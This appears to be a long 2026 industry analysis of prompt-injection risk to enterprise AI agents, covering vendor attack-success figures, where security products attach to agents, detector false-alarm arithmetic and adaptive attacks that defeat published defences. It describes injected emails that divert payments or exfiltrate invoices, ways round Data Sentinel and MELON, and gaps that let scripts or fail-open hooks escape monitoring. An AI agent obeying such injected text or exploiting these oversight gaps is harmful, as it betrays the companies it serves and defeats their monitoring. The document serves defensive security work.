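In the Atlas post described above, published on 22 December 2025, OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and wrote that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The post announced a security update after the automated attacker had found a new class of attacks. OpenAI said it was optimistic that finding and fixing attacks quickly could keep reducing the real risk, but that the nature of prompt injection makes firm guarantees difficult.

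News coverage focused on OpenAI's admission. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) reported experts' view that the risk was "a feature not a bug". The Decoder objected to comparing prompt injection with scams, because companies can train people to recognize a scam, whereas only OpenAI can repair its agent. It also said that using agents for banking or confidential documents would be hard to justify until somebody fixed the flaw.

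The statement is credible because OpenAI had a product to sell and nothing obvious to gain from the admission. But a startup might overstate it in a sales deck. A problem that is never fully solved could still become rare enough that most customers stop paying to prevent it.

### Results for the 2026 models

The rates have fallen a lot since then, at least for Anthropic's models. The table gives results for Claude Fable 5.1 from its *System Card* (2026), the report on the model's tests that Anthropic published at release. Gray Swan built the benchmark in the first row with Anthropic and other developers, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. It tests 37 scenarios with 1,804 attacks from public competitions. Shade, used in the coding and computer-use rows, is an automated attacker that learns to improve its injections. In computer use, the agent operates a computer through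 its screen, mouse and keyboard.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Injection safeguards | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 1, 10 and 15 | Off | 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% |
| Coding, Shade | 200 | Off | 9.26% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding, Shade | 200 | Probes on | 2.05% of attempts; 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | Off | 56.87% of attempts; 38 of 40 scenarios |
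| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | Probes on | 12.80% of attempts; 36 of 40 scenarios |
| Computer use, Shade | 200 | Off, then probes on | 0.07% of attempts; 2 of 14 scenarios both times |
| Browser, Anthropic's own test | 10 | Off | 2.64% of attempts; 10 of 110 scenarios |
| Browser, Anthropic's own test | 10 | Auto mode on | None |

The 0.1% benchmark result is excellent. It comes from five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, and in the tool-use scenarios, which are the closest to the invoice agent's work, no attack succeeded within 15 attempts. The coding results are much worse. Even with the probes on, the stronger version of Shade eventually succeeded in 36 of 40 scenarios.

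Anthropic attributes most of that to a fallback. Fable 5.1 has classifiers that watch for people using it to hack, and when one flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the stronger Shade test without probes, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests and accounted for every successful attack, while none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is nearly immune, because the classifiers chose which requests it received and may have diverted the attacks that would have worked on it. Customers get both models, so a safeguard against hacking has made them more vulnerable to prompt injection. Anthropic is working on how its classifiers interact.

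Attack success rates depend as much on the attacker as on the model. In the same 40 scenarios, with the probes off, the original Shade succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, and the stronger version succeeded in 90.93%. Anthropic considers the stronger attacker's advantage unrealistic because it trained on the test scenarios. A real attacker usually doesn't know the target's setup and risks discovery with every attempt. In other ways, the tests were easier to withstand than a real attack could be. Gray Swan had trained the original Shade on earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on the new ones, and Anthropic's browser attacks came from testing Opus 4.7. Nobody had revised any of these attacks to get past auto mode, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence of how well auto mode would withstand attacks designed to do so.

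Comparisons between dates can also mislead. Opus 5's attack success rate on the Gray Swan benchmark after 15 attempts was 2.0% in July and 4.8% in September. Between the two dates, Gray Swan supplied nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and Anthropic began to include the fallback model's answers.

The tasks in which a model is most vulnerable can also change from one version to the next. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that none of 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in the coding test. In computer use, attackers got through 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt without safeguards, and 57.1% with them. Fable 5.1 shows roughly the opposite pattern. A company that tested its agent in February and has since upgraded the model should test it again.

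Anthropic has released two more models since Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from late September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but also reports that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a section on prompt injection in that model's card. Comparing that section with the table above would help anyone choosing a model now.

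The Gray Swan benchmark compares other makers' models, though Anthropic published it. The best of these, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested them through their public services, which may have included extra safeguards. In a post on designing agents to resist injection, OpenAI reproduced an email attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers had reported in 2025, and said that it worked half the time in testing.

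### Whether better models remove the need for outside products

Some people at Anthropic, and some who write about it, think prompt injection is close to being solved. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" in a post that Willison (2026) quoted, and found that more exciting than its other test scores. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* made the same case, citing an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios with auto mode on, though it noted that the rate was 3.7% with auto mode off.

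For a company that uses a single maker's agent for ordinary office tasks, that case is fairly good. The probes and the classifier are already in the product, and the maker improves them without the customer doing anything. Good models are also getting cheaper. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, which is lower than Fable 5.1's. As prices fall, companies have less reason to save money by letting a weaker model read email from strangers. Makers also have advantages that a startup can't buy, including access to a model's hidden reasoning and the ability to retrain it.

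This is bad news mainly for startups that sell only a filter for incoming text. OpenAI has argued that such "AI firewalling" products don't usually catch fully developed attacks. OpenAI competes with these startups in a sense, which is a reason to discount its opinion a little. But a startup that sells a filter now has to show that it catches attacks the model maker's own probes miss, and a test on an unprotected model can't show that.

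But few large companies use only one maker's agents. The developers may have Claude Code, the office software may come with an agent built on Gemini, and a cheap downloadable model may sort the support tickets. An attacker can look for the weakest one. The Gray Swan comparison suggests that the difference between the best model and a typical one is larger than most improvements from one version to the next. Standardizing on the best model would help, but the company would then be exposed to one maker's mistakes, and software suppliers often choose the model inside their products. Fable 5.1's fallback shows that even a customer who pays for one model may be using two. An outside product can apply the same policy to all of a company's agents and keep one record of what they did.

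Better training also does little to prevent the diverted payment. The email behind it needn't contain a command, so a model that resisted every injected instruction could still pay the thief. A rule that money goes only to accounts already on file would stop the payment, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't know which accounts those are. The customer can write that rule in its own code or buy a product that enforces it. The need for the rule doesn't depend much on the model, so enforcing such rules seems to be the safest business for a startup.

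Anthropic itself chose which tests to publish and judged the successful browser attacks to be of low severity. It left out of the benchmark some older models that recent competitions had targeted, reasonably arguing that attacks written for a particular model make it look worse than the others. To its credit, it published results as bad as attacks succeeding in 36 of 40 scenarios. It also disclosed that Gray Swan had found an error in its own earlier tests, which had left thinking switched on in runs labelled "without thinking".

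That supports independent testing more than another layer of defence, and a startup that sells the defence isn't an independent judge of whether the customer needs it. Testing companies may not stay independent either. OpenAI has bought Promptfoo, a startup that makes software companies can use to attack their own agents.

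## Choosing where a security product attaches to an agent

A company that wants protection beyond what the model maker supplies has to choose where to connect it to the agent, and that choice limits what the product can do, however good its detector or rules are. A product that receives only the finished tool call can't trace it back to the email that led to it, and one that inspects the company's network traffic can't monitor an agent that runs entirely in Microsoft's cloud. The company also has to know that an agent exists before it can connect a product to it.

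### Finding the agents

Most security products protect only the agents that someone has connected to them, so they miss agents the company doesn't know about. To connect an agent, a developer adds code to it, an administrator turns on a setting where it runs, or someone changes the address at which it reaches its tools. A filter on all traffic leaving the company is a partial exception, because it can block a connection without identifying what opened it. But it can't apply rules written for a particular agent unless it can identify that agent's traffic.

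The London startup Geordie AI begins with this inventory. Kahn (2026), in *Geordie AI raises $30 million Series A to be ‘air traffic control’*, reports that its product looks for agents on employees' laptops, in the customer's own cloud and code, and inside software that suppliers host. It then maps the tools, plug-ins and data sources each agent can reach and flags risks. A separate module, Beam, tries to constrain agents by shaping their context, which presumably helps only as far as the model follows it.

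Geordie had about 30 customers in May 2026. One was the biotech company Owkin. Geordie's chief executive, Henry Comfort, said the product found three times more agents there than Owkin knew about. Geordie also said Owkin had reduced its risk exposure by $12 million to $13 million during a trial. That figure comes from Owkin's own formula and estimates potential losses, not money saved.

Zenity's platform also starts by mapping each agent's configuration, tools and data. According to *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M* (Deutscher, 2026), it can spot an agent that can modify a database it only needs to read. When an agent breaks a rule, Zenity blocks the action or shuts the agent down, depending on how serious the breach is. It also identifies the application and user session that launched the agent, which gives the security team someone to ask whether the agent should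 still have its permissions. Software can list those permissions but often can't determine whether anyone still wants the agent to have them.

Another way to find agents is to monitor network traffic. According to MSSP Alert, SurePath AI uses this method to detect unapproved AI tools and agents without connecting to every application. The method covers many tools but gives limited detail about each one. For example, traffic may show that a laptop is connecting to a language model, but not what the agent on it could do in the accounts system.

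Microsoft, ServiceNow and OpenAI offer their own tools for overseeing agents. Comfort argues that companies with agents from several makers need an independent tool to oversee them all. He has an obvious interest in saying so, though he also told Kahn that the main threat to Geordie is large suppliers selling the same thing to their existing customers. A company whose agents all run in Copilot Studio could reasonably start with Microsoft's list.

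### Inside the agent and its platform

The closest place to attach a security product is the agent's own program, where a developer can insert a check between the model's request for a tool call and the call's execution. This check can read or change the prompt, the model's answer, the arguments and the result, or stop the agent from continuing.

The drawback is that someone must add the code to every agent and keep it working as the underlying software changes. The code also can't monitor anything the agent starts outside its own program. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentSight* that a single shell command is enough to avoid monitoring. The check records that the agent ran a script, but not the files the script reads or the connections it opens in a separate process.

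Rein Security's product is a sidecar, a small helper program that runs alongside the agent. *Rein Security raises $25M to rein in insecure AI agents* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that it analyses users' prompts, calls to other software and database access, and learns what is normal for each agent. A company can use a sidecar only where it controls the machine or cloud account that runs the agent, so this approach suits an invoice agent built in-house but not one that runs inside Salesforce.

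A security product usually attaches to an agent on somebody else's platform through a hook, a point where the platform pauses and lets an outside program decide what happens next. Copilot Studio has a hook that runs before each tool call. According to Microsoft's developer instructions, the security product receives the user's message, recent chat history, the results of earlier tools, the values the agent is about to use and, optionally, the agent's explanation for choosing the tool. It then allows or blocks the call. In Microsoft's example, a user asks an agent to email a customer, the agent adds a blind copy to hacker@evil.com, and the product blocks the call.

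Products on the same hook can use different information. Zenity's setup guide says the product analyses the chat history, earlier tool results and the agent's reasoning along with the tool call. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector* says the company's product receives all of this but analyses only the tool's name and input values. It can therefore catch a suspicious address in the blind copy field, but not a contradiction between the call and the user's request.

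The hook has other limits that no security vendor can remove. A product must allow or block the whole call, so it can't delete the blind copy and let the rest of the email go. The hook doesn't run after a tool finishes, so a poisoned email reaches the model before the outside product sees it. It also doesn't cover Copilot Studio's older "classic" agents, which follow fixed flows. Microsoft says customers can't choose which data to share and warns that some providers may store or process it outside the customer's region.

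The product also has only one second to answer. According to Microsoft's developer page, a late answer counts as "allow" (failing open), so an attacker who found a way to slow the check down could get a call through unexamined. But CrowdStrike's instructions include a setting that lets an administrator choose to block instead (failing closed). Microsoft may have added the setting after writing its page. A customer can check whether late calls are allowed or blocked by disconnecting the security product in a test environment and watching what the agent does.

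Claude Code's hooks give an outside program more opportunities to intervene. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes hooks that run before and after tool calls, and administrators can install ones that employees can't switch off. Hooks fail open by default, so if a script or web service doesn't answer in time, the call goes on to Claude Code's normal permission check. If someone mistypes the script's location, the script never runs, and the only sign is an error notice. A script that ends with code 1, the usual Unix signal for failure, usually doesn't block anything, because the code for blocking is 2. A company can make the agent stop in these cases by setting the `onFailure` option.

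### Gateways in front of the model and the tools

A gateway is a server that passes messages between two systems and can inspect or stop them on the way. A gateway in front of the model receives every prompt and answer. Since prompts carry the earlier conversation, it can check the clerk's request, the supplier's email and the proposed payment together. It can also apply one policy to models from several makers. It can't monitor a tool while it runs, and receives only the result that comes back in the next prompt. It also misses agents whose vendor calls the model from its own servers.

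Portkey makes a gateway of this kind, which will become part of Palo Alto Networks' AI security platform, according to that company's *Securing and Governing AI Agents At Scale Through A Unified AI Gateway*. A single server that handles every conversation is convenient for defenders but also an attractive target. On 24 March 2026, two compromised releases of the popular gateway LiteLLM were available to download for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traced the probable cause to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used when building its software. Customers who ran the official packaged version were not affected because it specified exact versions of its components.

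The other common gateway sits between agents and MCP servers, programs that offer tools or data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common connection standard. Runlayer, a New York startup founded in 2025, sells one. SecurityWeek's *Runlayer Emerges From Stealth Mode With $11 Million in Funding* reports that customers can deploy MCP servers that have already passed a security review, log calls to local and remote servers, and set permissions through their existing login systems. Runlayer has also built detectors for attacks that use MCP. David Soria Parra, one of the protocol's creators, advises the company.

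Two research designs show why a gateway between an agent and its tools is a strong position. In *Mandato* (2026), agents connect to the gateway as though it were the tool server, so every call and result passes through it. The real servers accept connections only from the gateway, so an agent can't bypass it. If the gateway can't reach a decision, it blocks the call, and it can hold a payment for a person to review. The gateway in *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) acts earlier, by leaving forbidden tools off the list that the model receives. For example, the list for an agent that only answers questions about invoices would not include a payment tool.

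An MCP gateway can also be easy to roll out. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes a deployment in which an employee installs one connector, signs in with a company account and gets access to every server behind the gateway. But the gateway doesn't normally receive the clerk's request or the model's reasoning. It also covers only tools that use MCP, so an agent that can run shell commands, or that has a password for the payments system, may be able to bypass it.

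### On the computer and on the network

Coding agents and desktop assistants often run on an employee's own machine, with that employee's files and access. Manifold, which raised $8 million in March 2026, installs software there that needs no gateway. According to SiliconANGLE's *Manifold raises $8M to secure autonomous AI agents on enterprise endpoints* (2026), the software records the files an agent opens, the commands it runs and its connections to MCP servers, databases and other services, then looks for unusual behaviour. The article describes detecting such behaviour so that a security team can respond, but says little about stopping it.

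Monitoring software on the machine can record the effects of a shell command that code inside the agent misses, but those records may not show why the agent ran the command. AgentSight, an open-source research tool, tries to find the reason. It uses eBPF, a way of running small monitoring programs inside the operating system's core, to record system activity and to read messages between the agent and the model before encryption and after decryption. In one test, a project's instructions led a coding agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent sent a system file listing user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight connected 521 recorded events into a chain of 37, and a second language model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task. The tool slowed work by 2.9% on average, and it observes attacks but doesn't block them.

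AgentSight can lose track of an attack when part of it is delayed. An injected agent might schedule a malicious script to run an hour later, after the agent has closed. The operating system then starts the script, so AgentSight no longer connects it to the agent. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) solve this by labeling every file the agent writes, so that whatever later opens the file inherits the label. Their tool traced two such attacks to the conversations that caused them and slowed work by at most 8%. They haven't measured how often the labels spread to harmless activity.

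Inspecting network traffic requires the least work from the agent's developers. A proxy for outbound traffic can block requests to unknown addresses and, if the company lets it decrypt the traffic, examine calls to the payments system. Without decryption, it can detect little more than which systems are communicating. Requests that stay inside a supplier's cloud, such as those a Copilot Studio agent makes to read a SharePoint list, never pass through the proxy.

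### Delay and failure

Where a product attaches has little effect on speed. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) tested the same policy in four places, over five runs of 3,080 calls. The median decision took 39.5 milliseconds in the agent's code, 43.9 at a hook, 54.7 at a network proxy and 91.8 at an MCP gateway. All four figures include time spent in the policy engine and audit log, and the proxy and gateway figures also include the time taken to forward allowed calls. For refused calls, which are not forwarded, the gateway still took about 50 milliseconds longer than the agent's code.

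The check itself can add almost no delay. In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), looking up a call in a simple permission list added 0.1 milliseconds or less. A model typically takes between half a second and 30 seconds to respond, according to *Prompts Don't Protect*, so few users would notice the delay at even the slowest of these positions. A product that asks another language model to judge each call can add much more delay, which is a particular problem at a hook that allows one second.

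In the table, the delays in milliseconds are additions to the 39.5 measured in the agent's code.

| Attachment point | Can see | Can block | Misses | Delay | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code in or beside the agent (Rein) | Prompts, answers, calls, results | Any step it controls | What scripts do in other processes | Baseline | Depends on how the developer wrote it |
| Platform hook (Zenity) | What the platform sends | Usually whole tool calls | Anything the platform leaves out | +4 ms | Often allows the call |
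| Model gateway (Portkey) | Prompts and answers | Either one | Tools running; agents that call models elsewhere | One more network step | Agents lose the model unless they can bypass it |
| MCP gateway (Runlayer) | MCP calls and results | Calls, results, access to tools | User's request, reasoning, tools outside MCP | +52 ms | Refuses calls in the *Mandato* design |
| Software on the computer (Manifold) | Files, commands, connections | Varies; research tools only observe | Agents in a supplier's cloud | 0.4–8% slower in research tools | Agent probably continues unobserved |
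| Network inspection (F5) | Traffic that crosses it, if decrypted | Requests and responses | Purpose; traffic inside a supplier's cloud | +15 ms | Blocks or allows, depending on setup |

A gateway that fails closed stops every agent behind it when it breaks. That is probably still the right choice for the invoice agent, since a late payment is easier to fix than a stolen one. A company might prefer a gateway that fails open for an agent that only answers questions about opening hours.

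### One poisoned email

Suppose a company has built the invoice agent itself, runs it on its own server and connects it through MCP to the inbox, accounts system and payments system. A supplier's email arrives containing a thief's account number.

1. **The email.** It enters as the result of a tool call. Code in the agent and the MCP gateway can both examine it before the model does. So can a model gateway, which receives it in the next prompt, and a hook that runs after tool calls. Software on the server and network inspection can read it only if they have access to the decrypted text. In Copilot Studio, an outside product would receive it only when the agent was about to make its next call.
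2. **The reasoning.** Code in the agent and the model gateway get whatever explanation the model's maker includes in the answer. Copilot Studio's hook may pass one on too. The MCP gateway gets nothing. For a diverted payment, the explanation may sound perfectly innocent anyway.
3. **The payment call.** The supplier, the amount and the account number are now in one structured request. Code in the agent, a hook before the call and both gateways can all read it. Network inspection can read it after decryption. Software on the server can see the connection, but may not see the account number.
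4. **The payment.** The payments system sends an instruction to the bank. None of the six attachment points sees this happen. At best they see a message confirming that the payment is scheduled.

A product that looks for malicious text therefore needs to be in place at the first step. A rule about bank accounts can wait until the third step, and it would work equally well at several attachment points because it needs only the account number in the call and the list of accounts already on file.

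They stop being equal if the agent can also run code and has the payments system's password, because an attacker could then have it send the payment request directly, bypassing the MCP gateway. The company can prevent this by making the payments system accept requests only from the gateway, as in *Mandato*, or by putting the rule in the payments system itself, which doesn't require an agent security product.

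### F5's argument for buying Zenity

A security product can't monitor everything from a single attachment point, which is the technical case for the largest purchase in this part of the market. F5, whose software inspects application traffic, announced on 3 December 2026 that it would buy Zenity for about $700 million. Kunal Anand, F5's chief product officer, argued that inspecting traffic is no longer enough because "a perfectly valid request can still be the wrong action". *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million* (Otto, 2026) summarizes his example, in which a hidden instruction in a calendar invitation leads an agent to expose files and passwords, although each step is permitted.

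According to Anand, F5 can block traffic but doesn't know what an agent is supposed to be doing, while Zenity does know but can enforce its rules only as far as its connections to each platform allow. The limits of Copilot Studio's hook support the claim about Zenity. However well Zenity understood an agent, it would have one second to answer and couldn't edit the call.

Combining traffic inspection with a hook still leaves gaps. In the ShareLeak attack, the agent sent requests to SharePoint and Outlook. If those requests never left Microsoft's cloud, F5 could not have inspected them, and the customer would have depended on the hook alone.

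Knowing an agent's purpose also does little to stop a diverted payment, because paying suppliers is exactly what the invoice agent is for.

F5 has a commercial interest in describing the problem as two halves, because it already sells a product for one half and is buying Zenity for the other. It has not yet combined them, but plans to train Zenity's models on F5's traffic data and use Zenity's information about each agent to improve F5's own controls. Customers can already use Zenity on their agent platforms alongside another supplier's network proxy, so F5 will have to show that its combination catches attacks that this arrangement misses.

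## Detecting injected text and suspicious behaviour

A detector is a classifier or language model that judges whether text or behaviour looks malicious. Some detectors check the text an agent receives, such as a supplier's email, and others check what the agent does afterwards. Companies like detectors because they can add one without changing the agent's model, but every detector makes mistakes, and a capable attacker can learn to cause them.

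### How a text detector works

Most text detectors are small classifiers, and developers build them in much the same way:

1. The developer collects many passages and labels each one as an attack or as harmless.
2. Training adjusts a small language model until it separates the two groups.
3. The trained classifier gives each new passage a score for how much it resembles the attacks.
4. Ordinary code compares the score with a threshold.
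5. If the score is above the threshold, the product blocks the passage, alerts someone or just records it.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) identifies three detectors built this way: Meta's Prompt Guard, PIGuard and one from Protect AI. All three are based on BERT, a type of small language model that Google introduced in 2018, and differ slightly in size and training data. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard* lists two sizes of the second version, with 86 million and 22 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Leading models are thousands of times larger, so these detectors can check every email at little cost.

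A developer can instead use a second language model to check for injected text. In a sample configuration from OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, GPT-4.1 mini flags an injection when its confidence reaches 0.7. It checks the conversation as well as the latest passage, so it can flag a response that contains financial data unrelated to the user's request. A small classifier that reads one email at a time can't make that comparison. But the second model also reads the attacker's text and can be manipulated by it, a weakness that Narisetty and colleagues note in guidance from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes advice on software security.

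Lakera Guard, the best-known commercial detector, screens a model's inputs and outputs, including retrieved documents and results from MCP servers. Much of its attack data comes from Gandalf, an online game in which players try to persuade a chatbot to reveal a password. SalesTechStar's *Check Point Acquires Lakera to Deliver End-to-End AI Security for Enterprises* puts the collection at more than 80 million attack patterns, and Lakera says it learns from 100,000 new Gandalf attacks a day. Few competitors have a comparable source of human-written attacks. In the original game, though, players type directly to a chatbot to get a secret. A thief trying to steal money through the invoice agent would hide a request in ordinary business text, so the size of the collection is better evidence that Lakera Guard can detect attacks on chatbots than that it can detect poisoned invoices.

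Some passages can't be labelled correctly from their text alone. For example, neither a person nor a detector can reliably label "Our bank details have changed" without information about who owns the new account.

### Choosing a threshold

A lower detection threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. Lakera offers four settings, from L1, described as lenient with very few false positives, to L4, described as paranoid with very few missed attacks. The default is L4, the setting with the most false alarms.

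Lakera Guard's confidence levels are rankings, not probabilities. According to *Lakera Guard guardrail*, Mozilla.ai's connector converts them to numbers, from 0.2 for the least confident level to 1.0 for the most confident. A score of 1.0 therefore doesn't mean that an attack is certain.

Lakera's *SaaS policies* describes a simulator that shows how often each setting would have flagged a customer's past traffic. This helps the customer estimate how many alarms to expect, but someone has to read the flagged items to find out which alarms would have been right.

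### A 98% detector and a million tool results

Lakera is now part of the security company Check Point, which claimed detection rates above 98%, false positives below 0.5% and a delay under 50 milliseconds when it announced the purchase. The announcement did not specify the test set or the sensitivity setting. Both matter because almost any detector can reach 98% detection if it is allowed to flag enough harmless text.

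Suppose the detector catches exactly 98% of injections and flags exactly 0.5% of harmless results, and that a company's agents read a million tool results, of which 100 contain injections. The detector catches 98 injections and misses 2, but it also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless results. Only about 2% of its roughly 5,100 alarms are real.

In general, if b is the share of results that contain an injection, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is:

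d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator dominates, however good d is. The table keeps Lakera's two rates fixed and changes only how common injections are.

| Injections per million results | Caught | Missed | Harmless results flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98 | 2 | About 5,000 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 980 | 20 | 4,995 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 9,800 | 200 | 4,950 | 66% |

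An agent that reads submissions from a public web form may be closer to the bottom row, and one that reads mostly known suppliers is probably near the top row or above it. Hardly any company knows its own rate. For half the alarms in the top row to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall about fiftyfold, to 0.01%.

If the product blocks everything it flags, the company loses about 5,000 harmless results to stop 98 attacks. Agents also read many results in one task. If false alarms are independent, a payment run that reads 20 harmless emails has a 9.5% chance of triggering at least one (1 − 0.995^20). In practice false alarms will cluster, because a supplier whose standard email looks suspicious will trigger the detector every week. That supplier gets paid late until someone adds an exception, which also helps a thief who can imitate the supplier get past the detector.

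Alerting lets the agent keep working, but people have to review the alerts. At two minutes each, reviewing 5,100 alerts takes about 170 hours, a month's work for one person. About 50 out of every 51 alerts are false. An alert protects the invoice agent only if someone reads it before the payment goes out.

A middle option is to let the agent keep reading and looking things up after a flagged email, but require a person's approval before it pays anyone or sends email outside the company. Most false alarms would then cause no disruption, because most flagged text doesn't lead to a risky action. This would help much less with an agent that makes payments in nearly every task.

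Lakera sensibly advises customers to begin in a detection-only mode, calibrate the product on about 6,000 representative items, and then turn on blocking in stages, starting with high-confidence detections. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, 6,000 harmless items produce about 30 false alarms, enough for a rough estimate of that rate. But if one item in 10,000 is an injection, the sample will probably contain none, so the calibration will provide almost no information about what the detector will miss.

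### Attackers who adapt

The 98% rate in the arithmetic above applies to a particular set of attacks and can change with different ones. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of Attention Tracker, a research detector that scored perfectly on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of attacks on another. When attackers adjusted only the separator between the harmless text and the injection, it missed all of them.

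Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions carried out the broadest test of this problem in October 2025. They attacked twelve published defences, most of which had reported near-zero attack success rates. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the twelve were defences against jailbreaks, and the rest were mainly for prompt injection.

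Every attack ran in a loop that proposed some text, scored how close it came to working, and kept and revised the best attempts. The researchers ran the loop in four ways. The first used the model's internal calculations to choose better words, but they found this method unreliable and tried it on only one defence. The second trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, with five attempts in each session. The third was an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrote promising injections for up to 800 queries while a second model graded them from 1 to 10. In the fourth, more than 500 human contestants competed for $20,000 in prizes and could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as they revised their text.

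Three of the defences add text to the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but the evolutionary search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The third, RPO, uses an optimized prompt to resist jailbreaks and failed in 98% of cases. Another three defences train the model itself. The attackers beat StruQ and Circuit Breakers every time, and their success rate against MetaSecAlign, a relative of the SecAlign method, rose from 2% to 96%.

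Four were text detectors: Google's commercial Model Armor and the three built on BERT. The researchers tested them on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which agents do office-style tasks while reading planted injections. The table gives the results for agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks the agent still completed with the detector on.

| Detector | Utility | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
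|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

Prompt Guard barely disrupted the agent's work because it blocked little, and it let through nearly as many of the old attacks as using no detector. PIGuard stopped the most attacks, but the agent completed barely half as many tasks with it as without it. The researchers doubt that PIGuard would keep even this modest protection if it were tuned to produce an acceptable number of false alarms.

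The injections that got through often looked like routine office messages. One that Protect AI's detector missed was a note saying that a new company policy required every calendar change to be logged by deleting a certain file. A detector strict enough to flag that note would also flag many real company policies.

The last two defences rely on a secret. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the untrusted text, and raises an alarm if the key doesn't come back. The attackers got past it by redefining the task so that the model still appeared to cooperate. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time asking it only to summarize what its tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the untrusted text rather than the user. An attack that didn't exploit this design succeeded 76% of the time against an agent running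 on Meta's Llama 3.3. When the attacking model was given details of how MELON worked, it wrote injections that told the agent to ignore them if it was only summarizing, which raised the success rate to 95%.

At least one human contestant succeeded in every challenge they were set. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the evolutionary search attacked, the search succeeded in 69%. The best individual managed 75%, so much of the human advantage came from having many contestants. Zhan, Fang and colleagues had similar results with a different set of eight defences in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, bypassing all of them with success rates above 50%.

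These results are bad for detectors, but they don't show how often real attacks would succeed. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a determined attacker could break each defence, and deliberately ignored the expense. Their search received the detector's confidence score after every attempt, which an outsider sending emails would not normally see. The models are also old by now, and the same detectors might add more protection, or less, to a 2026 model that already resists most injections. Lakera Guard was not among the twelve defences tested. The researchers also left out AgentDojo's banking tasks, which are the most like the invoice agent's, because they considered them less realistic for agents at the time.

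### Whether detectors make attacks too expensive

A vendor can accept all of this and reply that its detector makes attacks harder and is only one layer of protection. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, saying that detectors can block unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks and are a useful but limited part of a broader defence.

Their own figures suggest that a detector typically adds only a few dozen queries, a trivial expense for an attacker hoping to divert a large payment. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success rose from 13 without a detector to between 21 and 46 with one. The median leaves out scenarios where the search never succeeded, so it understates PIGuard's effect. But on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, Prompt Guard did not change the success rate, and the median fell from 58 queries to 45.

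Attackers can test injections in private before sending one to a victim. Anyone can download Prompt Guard or PIGuard, and an attacker could open an account with a commercial detector. Needing many attempts would be a more serious obstacle if each one had to be an email to the victim, because forty suspicious emails from the same supplier should get somebody's attention, even in a company that ignores most alerts.

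Attackers don't always need feedback from the target. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) describes a contest in which contestants got past the defences of a simulated email assistant without seeing the model's output. One grand prize winner complained that a real attacker "would test on their own accounts first". A team from the security company Trend Micro, which took first prize (the second-highest score), said its experience building injection detectors had helped early on.

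The case for layering defences is stronger when the layers fail for different reasons. Nasr and colleagues still got through when they combined several detectors, presumably because text that sounds like office routine fools them all. A detector is more useful in front of an agent that can pay only accounts already on file, since no wording can make the agent pay any other account. The detector then mainly reduces the number of attacks that reach the payment restriction and warns the company that someone is attempting them. That is worth paying something for, though perhaps not much if the model's maker already includes a similar check.

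### Judging a sequence of actions

Behaviour detectors start from the fact that an attack on an agent eventually has to make it do something. Suppose that a supplier's email contains hidden instructions to steal the company's unpaid invoices, and the invoice agent follows them:

1. It reads the supplier's email, as it does with every email.
2. It looks up all unpaid invoices in the accounts system, which it also does whenever the clerk asks what is due.
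3. It emails a list to an outside address, as it does when a supplier asks about a late payment.

The agent has permission for each step, and a check that examines one call at a time could reasonably allow all three. Together, the steps are suspicious because one supplier's email led to a search of every supplier's invoices and then to a message sent outside the company.

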